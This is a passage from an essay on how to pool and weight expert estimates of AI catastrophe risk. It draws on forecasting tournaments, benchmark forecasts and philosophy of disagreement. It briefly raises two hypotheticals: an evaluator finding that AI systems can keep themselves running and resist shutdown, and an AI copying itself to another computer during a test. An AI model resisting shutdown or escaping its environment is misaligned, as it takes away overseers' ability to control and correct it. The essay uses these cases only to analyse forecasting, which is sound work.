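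An organiser who knows Dana, Eli and Fay's p(doom)s when choosing the scoring questions could produce almost any pooled estimate. Ten reasonable questions that Dana answers well would give 2.2%, while ten that Fay answers well would give 36.5%. Either set could look respectable to a reader who saw only that one.

The simplest safeguard is to fix the seed questions before anyone gives a probability of catastrophe. People who disagree about AI risk could each nominate questions, and the organiser could draw the final set at random from the combined list. This may take a while. Cooke and colleagues say that organisers often spend more time agreeing on seed questions than writing them, even in fields such as glaciology.

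The organiser should also recalculate the pooled estimate with different subsets of the questions, as Cooke and colleagues did for the ice sheets, and publish the range of results next to the equal-weight figure. If leaving out three questions moves the estimate from 2% to 30%, readers need to know that before they rely on either figure.

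## Whether short-run accuracy says anything about AI catastrophe

An organiser can weight people by past accuracy only if they have answered seed questions as well as given a probability of AI catastrophe. Participants in the XPT did both. By mid-2025, 38 of its shorter-range questions had resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on them with their estimates of long-run risk.

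### The 38 resolved questions

The questions covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI. Superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be chance. The educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile. On these questions, an organiser's choice between tournament participants and the public therefore affected accuracy far more than the choice among groups of participants.

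Two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend, also beat the typical individual. There is weak evidence that the median of everyone's forecasts beat the no-change rule, but the median didn't beat the trend rule. The rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

This makes weighting by accuracy awkward. The no-change rule would get more weight than most of the participants, yet it puts the chance of human extinction at zero every year, and that forecast will be scored as correct in every year that humans survive.

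### Who saw AI progress coming

The AI questions did separate the groups. These are the probabilities each group had given in 2022 to what then happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
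| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so. If the four outcomes were independent, we could multiply each group's probabilities together, and the results would favour the experts' forecasts by about 65 to 1. But the same wave of progress in language models led to all four. If they count as a single outcome, the evidence favours the experts by closer to 3 to 1.

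Experts also expected more progress in climate technology than superforecasters did, but here the experts' forecasts were less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, against median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The climate experts were presumably different people from the AI experts. Still, someone who expects all technology to move fast will seem accurate about AI but not about hydrogen, and it isn't obvious which of these results is the better guide to how far to trust their forecast of extinction.

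The pooled estimate therefore also depends on which seed questions the organiser chooses. Scoring on all 38 questions would give superforecasters and experts roughly equal weight, which leaves the linear pool of their medians for extinction from AI at 1.7%. Weights proportional to the averages in the table would give the experts 72% of the weight and raise the pool to 2.3%.

### A correlation near zero

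The institute's central finding is that individual participants with better short-run accuracy were about as worried about long-run risks as those with worse accuracy. It sorted participants into quarters by short-run accuracy and looked at each quarter's estimates of risk by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and estimates of the various long-run risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

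What this implies for performance weights depends on how steep the weights are. In a linear pool,

weighted mean − plain mean = r × c × s

where r is the correlation between people's weights and their credences, c is the standard deviation of the weights divided by the average weight, and s is the standard deviation of the credences. Suppose s is 15 percentage points. With gentle weights (c = 0.5) and a correlation of 0.05, weighting moves the pool by less than half a point, so the organiser might as well count everyone equally. But if one person out of 100 gets all the weight, as can happen with Cooke's method, c is about 10. A correlation of 0.1 then moves the pool by 15 points, and in a sample of 100 nobody can tell 0.1 from zero. Steep weights can change the answer a great deal, in a direction that luck may have chosen.

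Good judgement may still have something to do with the right p(doom). Even with all 169 participants, a correlation would have to reach about 0.15 to be distinguishable from chance, and luck makes real correlations look weaker. If luck accounted for three quarters of the variation in people's scores, a true correlation of 0.3 between skill and worry would show up as only 0.15. Scores based on 38 questions leave plenty of room for luck. Even when FutureSearch, which tests AI forecasting agents, compared nine of them on 1,430 yes-or-no questions, 14 of the 36 pairwise differences in accuracy were not statistically significant.

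Few of the 38 questions were about AI, and none was about whether people can control it. The questions also covered less than three years. According to Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, we can't learn much from older forecasts about accuracy over longer periods, because most past exercises have no baseline for comparison and gave forecasters weak or unclear incentives to be accurate.

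Evidence from outside the tournament is even thinner. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement noticed that a few of the top forecasters in a public contest over two years gave higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster. The commenter rightly added that the sample was tiny and that belonging to the same community could explain the pattern.

### A Millennium Prize problem, years early

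LEAP asks about AI specifically, and some of its forecasts can now be checked. In August and September 2025, it asked how likely AI was to solve, or substantially assist in solving, a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven mathematical problems with a $1 million prize each. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports the experts' median forecasts as 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040.

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI agents had solved a problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. About 10,000 agents had worked on it for 88 hours (Daily Baltic, *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed*, 2026). On 20 November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with the company's AI model Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The next day, independent mathematicians confirmed all 17 million lines of it with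 proof-checking software (Williams, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026).

The medians' Brier scores against these events are 0.81 for 2027, 0.64 for 2030 and 0.16 for 2040, compared with 0.25 for answering 50% each time. But experts, superforecasters and the public gave largely similar answers, so an organiser has almost no reason to shift weight from one group to another based on this result. The result does distinguish between individual experts, since a quarter of them had put the chance by 2030 at 50% or more and another quarter at 10% or less.

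The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, waits at least two years after publication before awarding one. Many panellists with low estimates argued that this made an award by 2027, or even by 2030, nearly impossible, so their doubt was partly about the institute's timetable. Panellists who read the question this way may have been less wrong about AI than their scores suggest.

Forecasters who gave low probabilities also relied on the base rate, noting that people had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years. At that rate, the chance of another solution would be about 9% by the end of 2027 and 19% by the end of 2030, which almost exactly match the panel's medians. Superforecasters are best known for starting from the base rate, and here that habit failed badly. Many forecasters who gave high probabilities had instead cited a remark by the head of Google DeepMind that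 his company was close to solving one of the problems. Another company solved one first, but the remark was still better evidence than the 25-year record.

### Benchmarks, revenue and risk levels

Coding forecasts went out of date even faster. In late 2025, LEAP asked how well the best AI system would do on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than forecast. The leap was smaller than it looks, because, as a commenter pointed out, the set had only 15 problems and earlier models had between them already solved three of the five that GPT-5.2 got right.

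The panel's next forecast also expected progress later than it came. In spring 2026 the panel forecast how long a software task AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The medians were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

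People who worry about AI have done better on questions like these. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed forecasts for the end of 2025 from 421 people, most of whom had heard of the survey through a newsletter about AI or its posts on X. Half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, and three quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

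| Forecast for the end of 2025 | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
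| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

This is a good record on benchmarks, and it counts against the idea that worried people are simply taken in by hype. Their largest error about the technology business was underestimating revenue. However, they forecast one year ahead, while the XPT's participants forecast nearly three. Some also answered after OpenAI's o3 had raised the FrontierMath score to 24% and the SWE-bench score to 71.7%.

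The survey had few people who were unworried about AI catastrophe to compare with the worried ones. Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later.

Three of the questions were more directly about danger. They asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of the risk its models posed in cybersecurity, in acting autonomously, and in helping people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The median forecasts were 60%, 65% and 30%, and the company raised all three ratings. The forecasts' average Brier score was 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for saying 50% every time. The forecasters mainly underestimated how much a model could help a non-expert make such weapons. So a group that was very good at predicting benchmark scores was mediocre at predicting risk ratings, even though it was forecasting only a year ahead and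 followed the company closely.

### From progress to catastrophe

Two people can make the same forecast for every AI benchmark and still give very different probabilities of extinction from AI. Suppose both think there is an 80% chance of AGI by 2070. One thinks AGI would bring a 1% chance of extinction and the other 20%, and neither sees any risk without AGI. Their overall estimates are 0.8% and 16%, and testing their forecasts of AI progress could not show which is right.

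When forecasters in the XPT assumed that AGI would arrive by 2070, the superforecasters still put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 1%, and the AI experts put it at 6%. So most of the disagreement would remain even if the experts turned out to be completely right about the pace of progress.

It can still be reasonable to trust someone's forecast of catastrophe less after they have misjudged AI progress, if the same reasoning produced both forecasts. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project, sceptical participants started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while worried participants started from what happened to many large mammals when humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. If a sceptic doubted that AI would soon do original mathematics, and that it could kill everyone, because they expected big changes to take a long time, then being wrong about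 mathematics removes some of the support for the second doubt. It doesn't affect the view of a sceptic who thinks it would be physically very hard to kill every human being.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, points out in a post quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Zvi, 2026) that a week before a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis appeared, forecasters still expected one in 2035. He argues that the methods behind the proof should make AI very good at anything people can test, including building better AI. This is a good reason to expect faster progress, but much weaker evidence of what the resulting systems would try to do or whether anyone could stop them, which is where the worried and the sceptical disagree most.

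### How much one question could change

The 2023 project tried to measure how much near-term events should change estimates for 2100. Participants looked for "cruxes", questions that would mostly resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates. For each crux, they said how likely each answer was and what their estimate would be if they learned it was true.

One of the best near-term cruxes was whether an independent evaluator would find that AI systems could keep themselves running outside a controlled environment and resist being shut down. The median pair of participants were 22.7 percentage points apart, and learning the answer would narrow that gap to about 21.5 points on average, a reduction of about a twentieth.

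An average can hide a large change, though. The institute gives the example of someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 25% and thinks a question has a 20% chance of being answered "yes". A "yes" would lower her estimate to 6.2%, and a "no" would raise it to 29.7%. Weighted by their probabilities, the two estimates average 25%, as they must if she is consistent, but a "yes" would still make her much less worried.

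Discussion changed the estimates less than that. The worried group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' hardly moved. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so partly because policymakers and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Both groups also thought it would be very informative to see whether their own peers changed their minds by 2030. That may be sensible, since a trusted colleague's change of mind usually means something has happened. But if an organiser pools such people's answers in 2030, some of them will be reporting one another's views.

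### Scoring people against each other

The XPT used reciprocal scoring for its long-run questions, which allows forecasts to be scored without waiting until 2030 or 2100. In the basic version that Karger and colleagues describe, the organiser randomly assigns highly accurate forecasters to separate teams, and each team predicts the other's median answer and gets feedback in days. Since the teams can't consult each other, their best strategy should be to think carefully about the question itself.

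Scoring forecasters on how well they predict others' forecasts works only if everyone expects the others to be trying. If forecasters expect the other team to put down a round number without thinking, they score best by putting down the same number, so the rules have to discourage collusion and lazy guessing. Karger and colleagues call the method a "silver standard" and would trust it only where it helps to predict real outcomes or reduces noise or bias. It seems to meet that condition on ordinary questions. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, from Telling the Future, reports that this kind of scoring identifies good forecasters almost as well as scoring them against events.

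The XPT participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of risk, which would be a reason to lower the pooled estimate if they are also better judges of the risks. But most participants gave low estimates, and people tend to assume that others think as they do. Suppose the true median is 1%, and two participants each guess a figure halfway between it and their own estimate. The one whose own estimate is 19% guesses 10%, which is 9 points too high. The one whose own estimate is 0.1% guesses 0.55%, which is less than half a point too low. Both made the same mistake, but the more worried participant's error is 20 times as large in percentage points. This could partly explain Karger and colleagues' finding that strong believers in AI risk overestimated other people's forecasts.

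Weights based on reciprocal scores would therefore favour people close to the existing median. If a group shared a mistake on a question with no other feedback, the weights would reward members for repeating it. The 38 resolved questions are a better test because they can show whether people who predicted others' forecasts well also predicted events well. Accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with long-run risk estimates, so something other than general forecasting skill must explain why good reciprocal scorers gave lower estimates.

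### What 2030 could settle

The next large set of XPT questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1. If he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91, which is almost no evidence. Other questions cover spending on computer research, the share of adults in the workforce and the share of the American economy that comes from software and information services. These will show which group better understood AI's effects outside benchmarks, where Epoch AI's forecasters struggled.

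The answers will also show whether people who were accurate over three years are still accurate over eight. If they aren't, it will be hard to defend weighting estimates for 2100 by accuracy on two-year questions. If they are, the case for performance weights will be stronger, though it will still require extrapolating from eight years to 78.

The absence of an AI catastrophe by 2030 would be almost no evidence about whether superforecasters or AI experts judge the risk better. Superforecasters gave a catastrophe by that date a 0.01% chance and AI experts gave it 0.35%, so both groups expect none, and that outcome would favour the superforecasters by only about 1.003 to 1.

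An organiser can learn more in 2030 by asking participants now what their probability for 2100 would be after each possible answer to the main questions, as the 2023 project did. Anyone who said that a finding of dangerous autonomy would raise their estimate from 1% to 5%, but still says 1% after such a finding, would have to explain why.

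## Whether experts can be picked without judging their conclusions

An organiser who wants to know how likely an AI catastrophe is can't find reliable experts by checking whose estimates are right, because anyone who could do that wouldn't need the experts. Past accuracy solves this problem in most fields, but not here, because participants' accuracy on the XPT's short-run questions had almost no connection with their estimates of long-run risk. The organiser may then be tempted to judge the experts by the estimates themselves.

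People who worry about AI tend to attribute scepticism to ignorance. Field, for instance, sorted objections to AI safety using a scheme from Yampolskiy's paper *AI Risk Denialism*, and compared such scepticism to the doubts about climate science that delayed policy, though Field adds that undue alarm could also do harm. Sceptics tend to say that safety researchers entered the field because they already believed in the danger, and now have careers that depend on that belief. Either explanation could be true of some people. But an organiser who chooses experts based on one of them will push the pooled estimate up or down without having learned anything about AI.

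In *Experts*, the philosopher Goldman (2001) considers the general problem of a novice who hears two experts contradict each other and doesn't know enough to say which is right. According to *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, the novice can try to assess either the issue or the people, and Goldman chose the people because experts know so much more about the issue. He lists five things the novice can consider: the experts' arguments, how many other experts agree with each of them, their credentials and standing among their peers, their interests and biases, and their track records.

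Unlike Goldman's novice, most people who organise a survey about AI catastrophe have an opinion worth using, so they need to know whether they may use it to choose experts.

### When an opinion is evidence about the person who holds it

Judging experts by their conclusions is sometimes reasonable. If a new doctor tells a patient that smoking is harmless, the patient has good reason to trust the doctor's other advice less.

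The same reasoning works with probabilities. Suppose an expert is either reliable or unreliable, and a listener gives each a 50% chance. A reliable expert says "high risk" with probability 0.9 if the risk really is high and 0.1 if it isn't. An unreliable expert says it half the time, whatever the risk is. If h is the listener's credence that the risk is high, the chance that a reliable expert says "high risk" is

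r = 0.9h + 0.1(1 − h)

By Bayes' theorem, the listener's trust in the expert after hearing "high risk" should be r / (r + 0.5).

For a listener who thinks high risk is 5% likely, r is 0.14, so their trust in the expert falls from 0.5 to 0.22. For a listener who thinks it is 60% likely, r is 0.58 and trust rises to 0.54. Neither has made a mistake, and even the sceptical listener takes the expert's view into account, raising their credence in high risk from 5% to 11%. The other listener's credence rises from 60% to 78%.

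Repeated disagreement can be much stronger evidence that a source is unreliable than a single disagreement. In *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, Christensen imagines a world where 99% of almanacs are right 98% of the time, and the other 1% come from a terrible publisher and are right 1% of the time. A reader who is sure that her own almanac is a good one compares it with a stranger's. If the entries are yes-or-no facts and the almanacs' errors are unrelated, one disagreement should lower her confidence in her own entry from 98% to 60%. But if they disagree on three entries out of three, the chance that the stranger has a bad almanac is over 99%, and she can trust her own again, even on the first entry.

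This works because the entries are independent and she has a special reason to trust her own almanac. Someone comparing experts on AI usually has neither advantage. Field found that opinions about AI tend to cluster, so ten disagreements may provide little more evidence than one. An organiser outside the dispute is like someone holding two strangers' almanacs, who knows after 17 disagreements that one almanac is almost certainly terrible, but not which.

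### How the same testimony drives listeners apart

Suppose the two listeners now hear from another expert, about whom they know just as little, who says the risk is low. The two experts' statements cancel out, so the listeners' credences in high risk return to 5% and 60%, but their trust in the experts doesn't return to 0.5.

| Listener's credence in high risk | Trust in the expert who said "high" | Trust in the expert who said "low" |
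|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.19 | 0.62 |
| 60% | 0.45 | 0.36 |

The experts then disagree about an unrelated question, such as whether a proposed law on computer chips would be enforceable. The expert who said "high" thinks it would be, and the other thinks it wouldn't. Both listeners start with a 50% credence that the law would be enforceable and assume that a reliable expert is right nine times in ten about this too. They hear the same testimony and reason correctly, but the sceptical listener's credence falls to 32% while the other listener's rises to 54%.

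Over many such questions, each listener can end up with a separate set of trusted experts. Nguyen, in *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, distinguishes a bubble, where people don't hear other voices, from an echo chamber, where they have learned to distrust them. These listeners are heading for an echo chamber. More testimony from the other side won't necessarily help, because they may take each new claim as further evidence that the speaker is unreliable.

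This is acceptable in a private person's judgement but not as the basis for a public estimate. Suppose the expert who said "high" gives catastrophe a 20% chance and the one who said "low" gives it 1%. With equal weights, the linear pool is 10.5%. An organiser who shares the first listener's opinion and weights the experts by trust would publish 5.5%, and one who shares the second listener's would publish 11.6%. Readers want to know what the experts think, but both trust-weighted figures also reflect the organiser's opinion. A sceptical legislator who treats the 5.5% as independent support for their own view is counting that opinion as evidence, and a worried legislator has no reason to accept weights based on the assumption that the worry is misplaced.

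### Grounds outside the dispute

Christensen proposes a rule, which he calls Independence, against using your own conclusion to discount someone who disagrees with it. In his main example, two friends with equally good records at mental arithmetic each work out an even split of a restaurant bill, and one gets $43 while the other gets $45. The first friend can't reasonably think, "It's $43, so she must have slipped, and I needn't worry that she disagrees." He has to judge how reliable she is without relying on the calculation that led him to $43.

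An organiser who avoids judging experts' conclusions may still consider how each expert reached an answer. In Christensen's *Formulating Independence*, a friend's total for a bill deserves less trust because the friend is bad at sums with sevens in them and the bill has three sevens. An organiser can likewise give less weight to someone who answered in ten seconds, or who put the risk by 2050 higher than the risk by 2100. Experts who disagree about the risk could agree to those adjustments without knowing whose estimates would lose weight. But an organiser who discounts someone because 0.1% is obviously too low is relying on the disputed reasoning.

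It isn't always clear whether a reason for dismissing someone depends on the claim in dispute. *Independence and New Ways to Remain Steadfast in the Face of Disagreement* (2016) offers counterexamples to the rule against relying on that claim, and Christensen answers a similar one. In it, Boris knows that Cho is reliable and knows nothing special about Quinn. Cho tells him that Peggy is at a party and that, if she is, Quinn is unreliable about where she is. Quinn says Peggy isn't there. It seems fair for Boris to dismiss Quinn, although he appears to be relying on the claim that Quinn disputes. Christensen replies that Boris needs only the fact that a reliable source made the claim and warned him about Quinn. Arguments about AI can have the same form, as when a safety researcher says that AI is very dangerous and that company staff therefore have a strong motive to deny it. But someone who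 trusts the researcher only because the warning sounds right lacks the separate evidence of reliability that Boris had for Cho.

A more serious difficulty arises when people disagree about nearly everything relevant. In 2007 the philosopher Adam Elga gave the example of two friends, Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion. Elga thinks that how far Ann defers to Beth should depend on how likely Ann would have thought Beth was to be right before working through the question. But Ann already thinks Beth is wrong about souls, rights and the treatment of dying infants, so she wouldn't expect Beth to be right about abortion either. Elga argues that if Ann sets those issues aside too, she has no definite opinion left about Beth's judgement. His rule therefore lets people give less weight to those who disagree with them about nearly everything relevant, and in practice they defer most to people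 who already share their views.

Researchers who disagree about AI catastrophe often also disagree about whether AI will have goals, how soon it will surpass people and whether anyone could switch it off. Elga's reasoning would let each camp discount the other because of these related disagreements, without mentioning p(doom). Christensen doubts that setting aside all the disputed questions leaves no basis for judging the other side. In Elga's example, Ann still knows that Beth is intelligent and honest and has heard the arguments. Christensen thinks the pressure to change one's mind weakens gradually as two people agree on less, which seems closer to how people ought to treat one another.

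An organiser also needs a default for people whose judgement can't be assessed on independent grounds. One option is to count them equally. Christensen describes a man in a foil hat who says Elvis told him that only people in foil hats can think straight. The man disputes so much that any argument against him relies on something he denies, so under this policy he would count as much as anyone else. The other option is to give people weight only as far as independent evidence shows that they judge well. This excludes the man in the hat, but hardly anyone has shown good judgement about human extinction, so a strict organiser would have almost nobody left to ask. A sensible compromise is to require modest evidence of general competence and then count people equally.

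Independence remains controversial as a rule for individuals. *More Hope for Conciliationism* reports that philosophers have mostly reacted badly to the view usually built on it, that disagreement should make people much less confident. But the organiser of a pooled estimate has a further reason to follow the rule, because the estimate has to be useful to readers who disagree about the risk.

### Letting respondents weight each other

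Lehrer and Wagner (1981), in *Convergence to Consensus*, describe a method that takes the choice of weights away from the organiser. Each respondent divides a total weight of 1 among all the respondents, including themselves. If wᵢⱼ is the weight that person i gives person j, person i's revised credence is

wᵢ₁p₁ + wᵢ₂p₂ + … + wᵢₙpₙ

Everyone then repeats the step with the revised credences, and keeps going until the answers meet.

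In the earlier example, Dana, Eli and Fay put the chance of catastrophe at 1%, 5% and 50%. Dana and Eli respect each other's judgement but have little respect for Fay's.

| Weights from | To Dana | To Eli | To Fay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Eli | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Fay | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

After one round their credences are 7.5%, 7.9% and 31.2%. After two rounds they are 10.0%, 10.1% and 21.8%, and they eventually converge on 12.4%. Repeatedly multiplying the table of weights by itself gives the same result. Its rows become identical, with 0.4 for Dana, 0.4 for Eli and 0.2 for Fay, which are their weights in the final pool.

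One reason to repeat the step at least once is that if Dana respects Eli's judgement of people, and Eli thinks highly of Fay, Dana should perhaps listen to Fay a little more. But by the tenth round, Dana would need a view on how well people judge other people's ability to judge people, and so on, and nobody has such a view. The later rounds also add no new evidence about AI.

The method rewards stubbornness. If Fay gives herself a weight of 0.9 and the others 0.05 each, her share of the final pool rises from 0.2 to 0.5, and the consensus more than doubles, to 26.5%. Keith Lehrer defended the method mainly by arguing that anyone who refuses to average is in effect giving everyone else a weight of zero, which is dogmatic. That may be a fair criticism of Fay, who comes close to doing this, but the method gives her more influence as a result.

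Asking respondents to weight one another doesn't avoid judging experts by their conclusions. One respondent may give another a weight of only 0.1 because the other put the risk at 50%, in which case the weights reflect the respondents' opinions of the risk instead of the organiser's. Hiding the credences until everyone has assigned weights would help somewhat, but people in a small field usually know their colleagues' views. If two camps give each other zero weight, they never reach a consensus.

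Goldman also objects to how Lehrer and Wagner's method treats followers. If a guru's followers believe whatever the guru believes, anyone who respects the guru should apparently respect each follower too, so a larger following pulls the pool further toward the guru's view. But a follower's agreement is evidence only if the follower is more likely to agree when the guru is right than when the guru is wrong. Say an expert is nine times as likely to say "high risk" when the risk is high as when it is low. If a second, independent expert of the same quality agrees, the ratio rises to 81. Agreement from someone who repeats the first expert's view 80% of the time, whether or not it's true, leaves the ratio at 9.

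Coady, in *When experts disagree*, denies that this principle holds in general and finds Goldman's examples unconvincing. One possible reason for doubt is that a guru's large following might show that many people examined the guru and were impressed. That would help an organiser choose experts only if those people were good at judging gurus, which the organiser would have to find out separately.

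### Credentials, numbers and interests

Goldman points out that credentials also rest on agreement. Institutions certify people who have mastered the methods, and accepted the basic claims, that their own experts consider fundamental. A fellowship in AI safety is closer to the subject than a doctorate in machine learning, but those who award it may well prefer applicants who take the danger seriously. The organiser's own view of the risk can therefore still influence which institutions' credentials they accept.

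Goldman doesn't want novices to go by numbers alone. Even if creationists outnumbered evolutionary biologists, he wouldn't side with the creationists, because he thinks they depend more on a few leaders for their opinions. This is reasonable, but a creationist would describe the two groups differently. In AI, each camp tends to see the other as a few influential people with many followers. An organiser could examine how independent respondents' opinions are, without taking sides, by asking whom they have read, whom they have worked with and when they formed their view.

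Experts' interests are easier to check. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of reports sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. That gap is a good reason to discount the companies' reports. But checking for interests works best when only one side has something to gain. In AI both sides do, so an organiser who disqualified everyone with an interest would lose most of the people who know the subject.

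### Knowledge of the arguments

Giving more weight to people who know the arguments about AI risk seems fairer than giving it to people who accept them. Goldman distinguishes a field's primary questions, such as whether AI will cause a catastrophe, from its secondary ones, such as what evidence exists and what leading researchers make of it. Someone can know the answers to the secondary questions thoroughly and still be wrong about the primary ones. Goldman is willing to call such a person an expert in a weak sense, and an organiser can test for that kind of expertise without knowing how large the risk is.

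Picking experts by their knowledge also favors people who are more concerned, because knowledge and concern go together. In Field's survey, 29% of respondents who knew about instrumental convergence thought future AI systems would be tools without goals of their own, compared with 41% of the rest. Learning about the risks may make people concerned, or people who are already concerned may read more about them.

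Suppose 200 of 1,000 researchers have read the literature on AI safety. Of those 200, 60% are worried, compared with 35% of the other 800 and 40% of all 1,000. If reading caused the difference, the other 800 would be about as worried after reading the same literature, and 60% is the better guide to informed opinion. But the same numbers would appear if reading changed nobody's mind and worried people were more likely to read the literature (30% of them, against 13% of the unworried). Counting only the readers would then inflate the share of worried people from 40% to 60%. Surveying everyone once can't show which explanation is right.

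An experiment could test whether studying the arguments changes researchers' estimates. An organiser could pay a random half of a group of researchers to spend a week on the best work from both sides, then compare their estimates with the other half's. Field's randomly assigned readings took only a few minutes. The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project studied for even longer than a week and hardly changed their estimates, but the institute had picked them for their scepticism.

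Even if a week of reading clearly made researchers more worried, that would show only that the literature persuades people, which a bad argument can also do. People who know the technical terms of astrology are presumably more likely to believe in it, and the same is presumably true of climate science and worry about warming. Of the two fields, only climate science has predictions that outsiders can check.

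A better test would ask each respondent to write the strongest case for the view they reject. The organiser would mix these essays with genuine ones, and people who hold that view would try to tell them apart. A sceptic could pass by explaining instrumental convergence convincingly, and a worried researcher could pass by explaining why killing every human might be physically very hard. Neither would have to change their mind, but knowing only one side's vocabulary wouldn't be enough.

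Beliefs about AI risk can still affect the selection. Judges may decide that nobody who really understood their argument could reject it, and a worried organiser may choose as the opposing case a weak version of scepticism that any worried respondent could write. Letting each camp choose its own sample essays, and hiding the writers' names and estimates from the judges, would deal with much of this. The test would probably favour good writers, but there's no obvious reason to expect them to be on one side.

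### Credit for past predictions

Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. Most people today can't say whether there will be an eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see. If an astronomer keeps getting such predictions right, people who know no astronomy can conclude that she knows something they don't. Success is especially convincing when there were many possible answers, as in landing a spacecraft on the moon, because guessing is then very unlikely to work.

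Nguyen's *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers* considers subjects where outsiders can't pick experts without judging their conclusions. On these "cognitive islands", outsiders have no test of expertise and can't borrow one from a connected subject. They may pick bad experts, who then reinforce the mistakes that led to their being picked. AI catastrophe isn't completely cut off, because it's connected to AI progress, where predictions come true or fail every few months. But the connection is loose, because people can agree about progress and still disagree about catastrophe.

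An organiser's beliefs can affect which seed questions they choose. The risk of bias is greater when they give credit for predictions that people made on their own. Suppose an AI system copies itself to another computer during a test, and engineers notice and stop it within an hour. A worried researcher says she always expected such systems to try to escape. A sceptic says he always expected people to catch them. Both may have predicted correctly, and an organiser will probably be more impressed by the prediction that fits their own view.

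Both should get credit only if they wrote down probabilities beforehand for the attempt and for its discovery. Otherwise the organiser will tend to hear mostly about the predictions that came true, since someone who gave twenty vague warnings can usually find one that fits the news.

### Fixing the rules first

An organiser can prevent some bias in selecting experts by choosing the tests, pass marks and weights before seeing anyone's estimate. Then nobody can drop an arithmetic quiz because people whose estimates they disagree with did well on it.

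A rule for weighting experts can favour one side even if it is set before anyone answers, because an organiser who knows the field can often guess how the rule will affect the estimate. Anyone who has read Field's survey knows that weighting people by their knowledge of safety concepts will probably raise the estimate, and that weighting them by their knowledge of standard machine learning might lower it.

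An organiser can check a test of expertise by imagining that it favoured the opposite conclusion. If people who knew the safety literature tended to be less concerned about AI, would a worried organiser still want to give them extra weight? If not, the organiser valued the test for the answer it gave. A sceptic who wants to use forecasting records can ask whether they would still want to if better forecasters tended to be more concerned.

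Removing the estimates and having an outsider assign the weights would also help. But the outsider could still infer a good deal about a respondent's p(doom) from their employer and their opinion on whether AI will have goals, so the outsider should see only test results and facts such as how long the respondent spent on the survey.

The most promising arrangement is for people from both camps to agree on the rules before anyone answers, when neither side can be sure how the other's members will score. They would probably accept a basic test of whether experts know the arguments on both sides, a check for contradictory answers, and equal weights for everyone who passes. If they can't agree, the organiser can calculate the pooled estimate under each camp's rules and publish both results.
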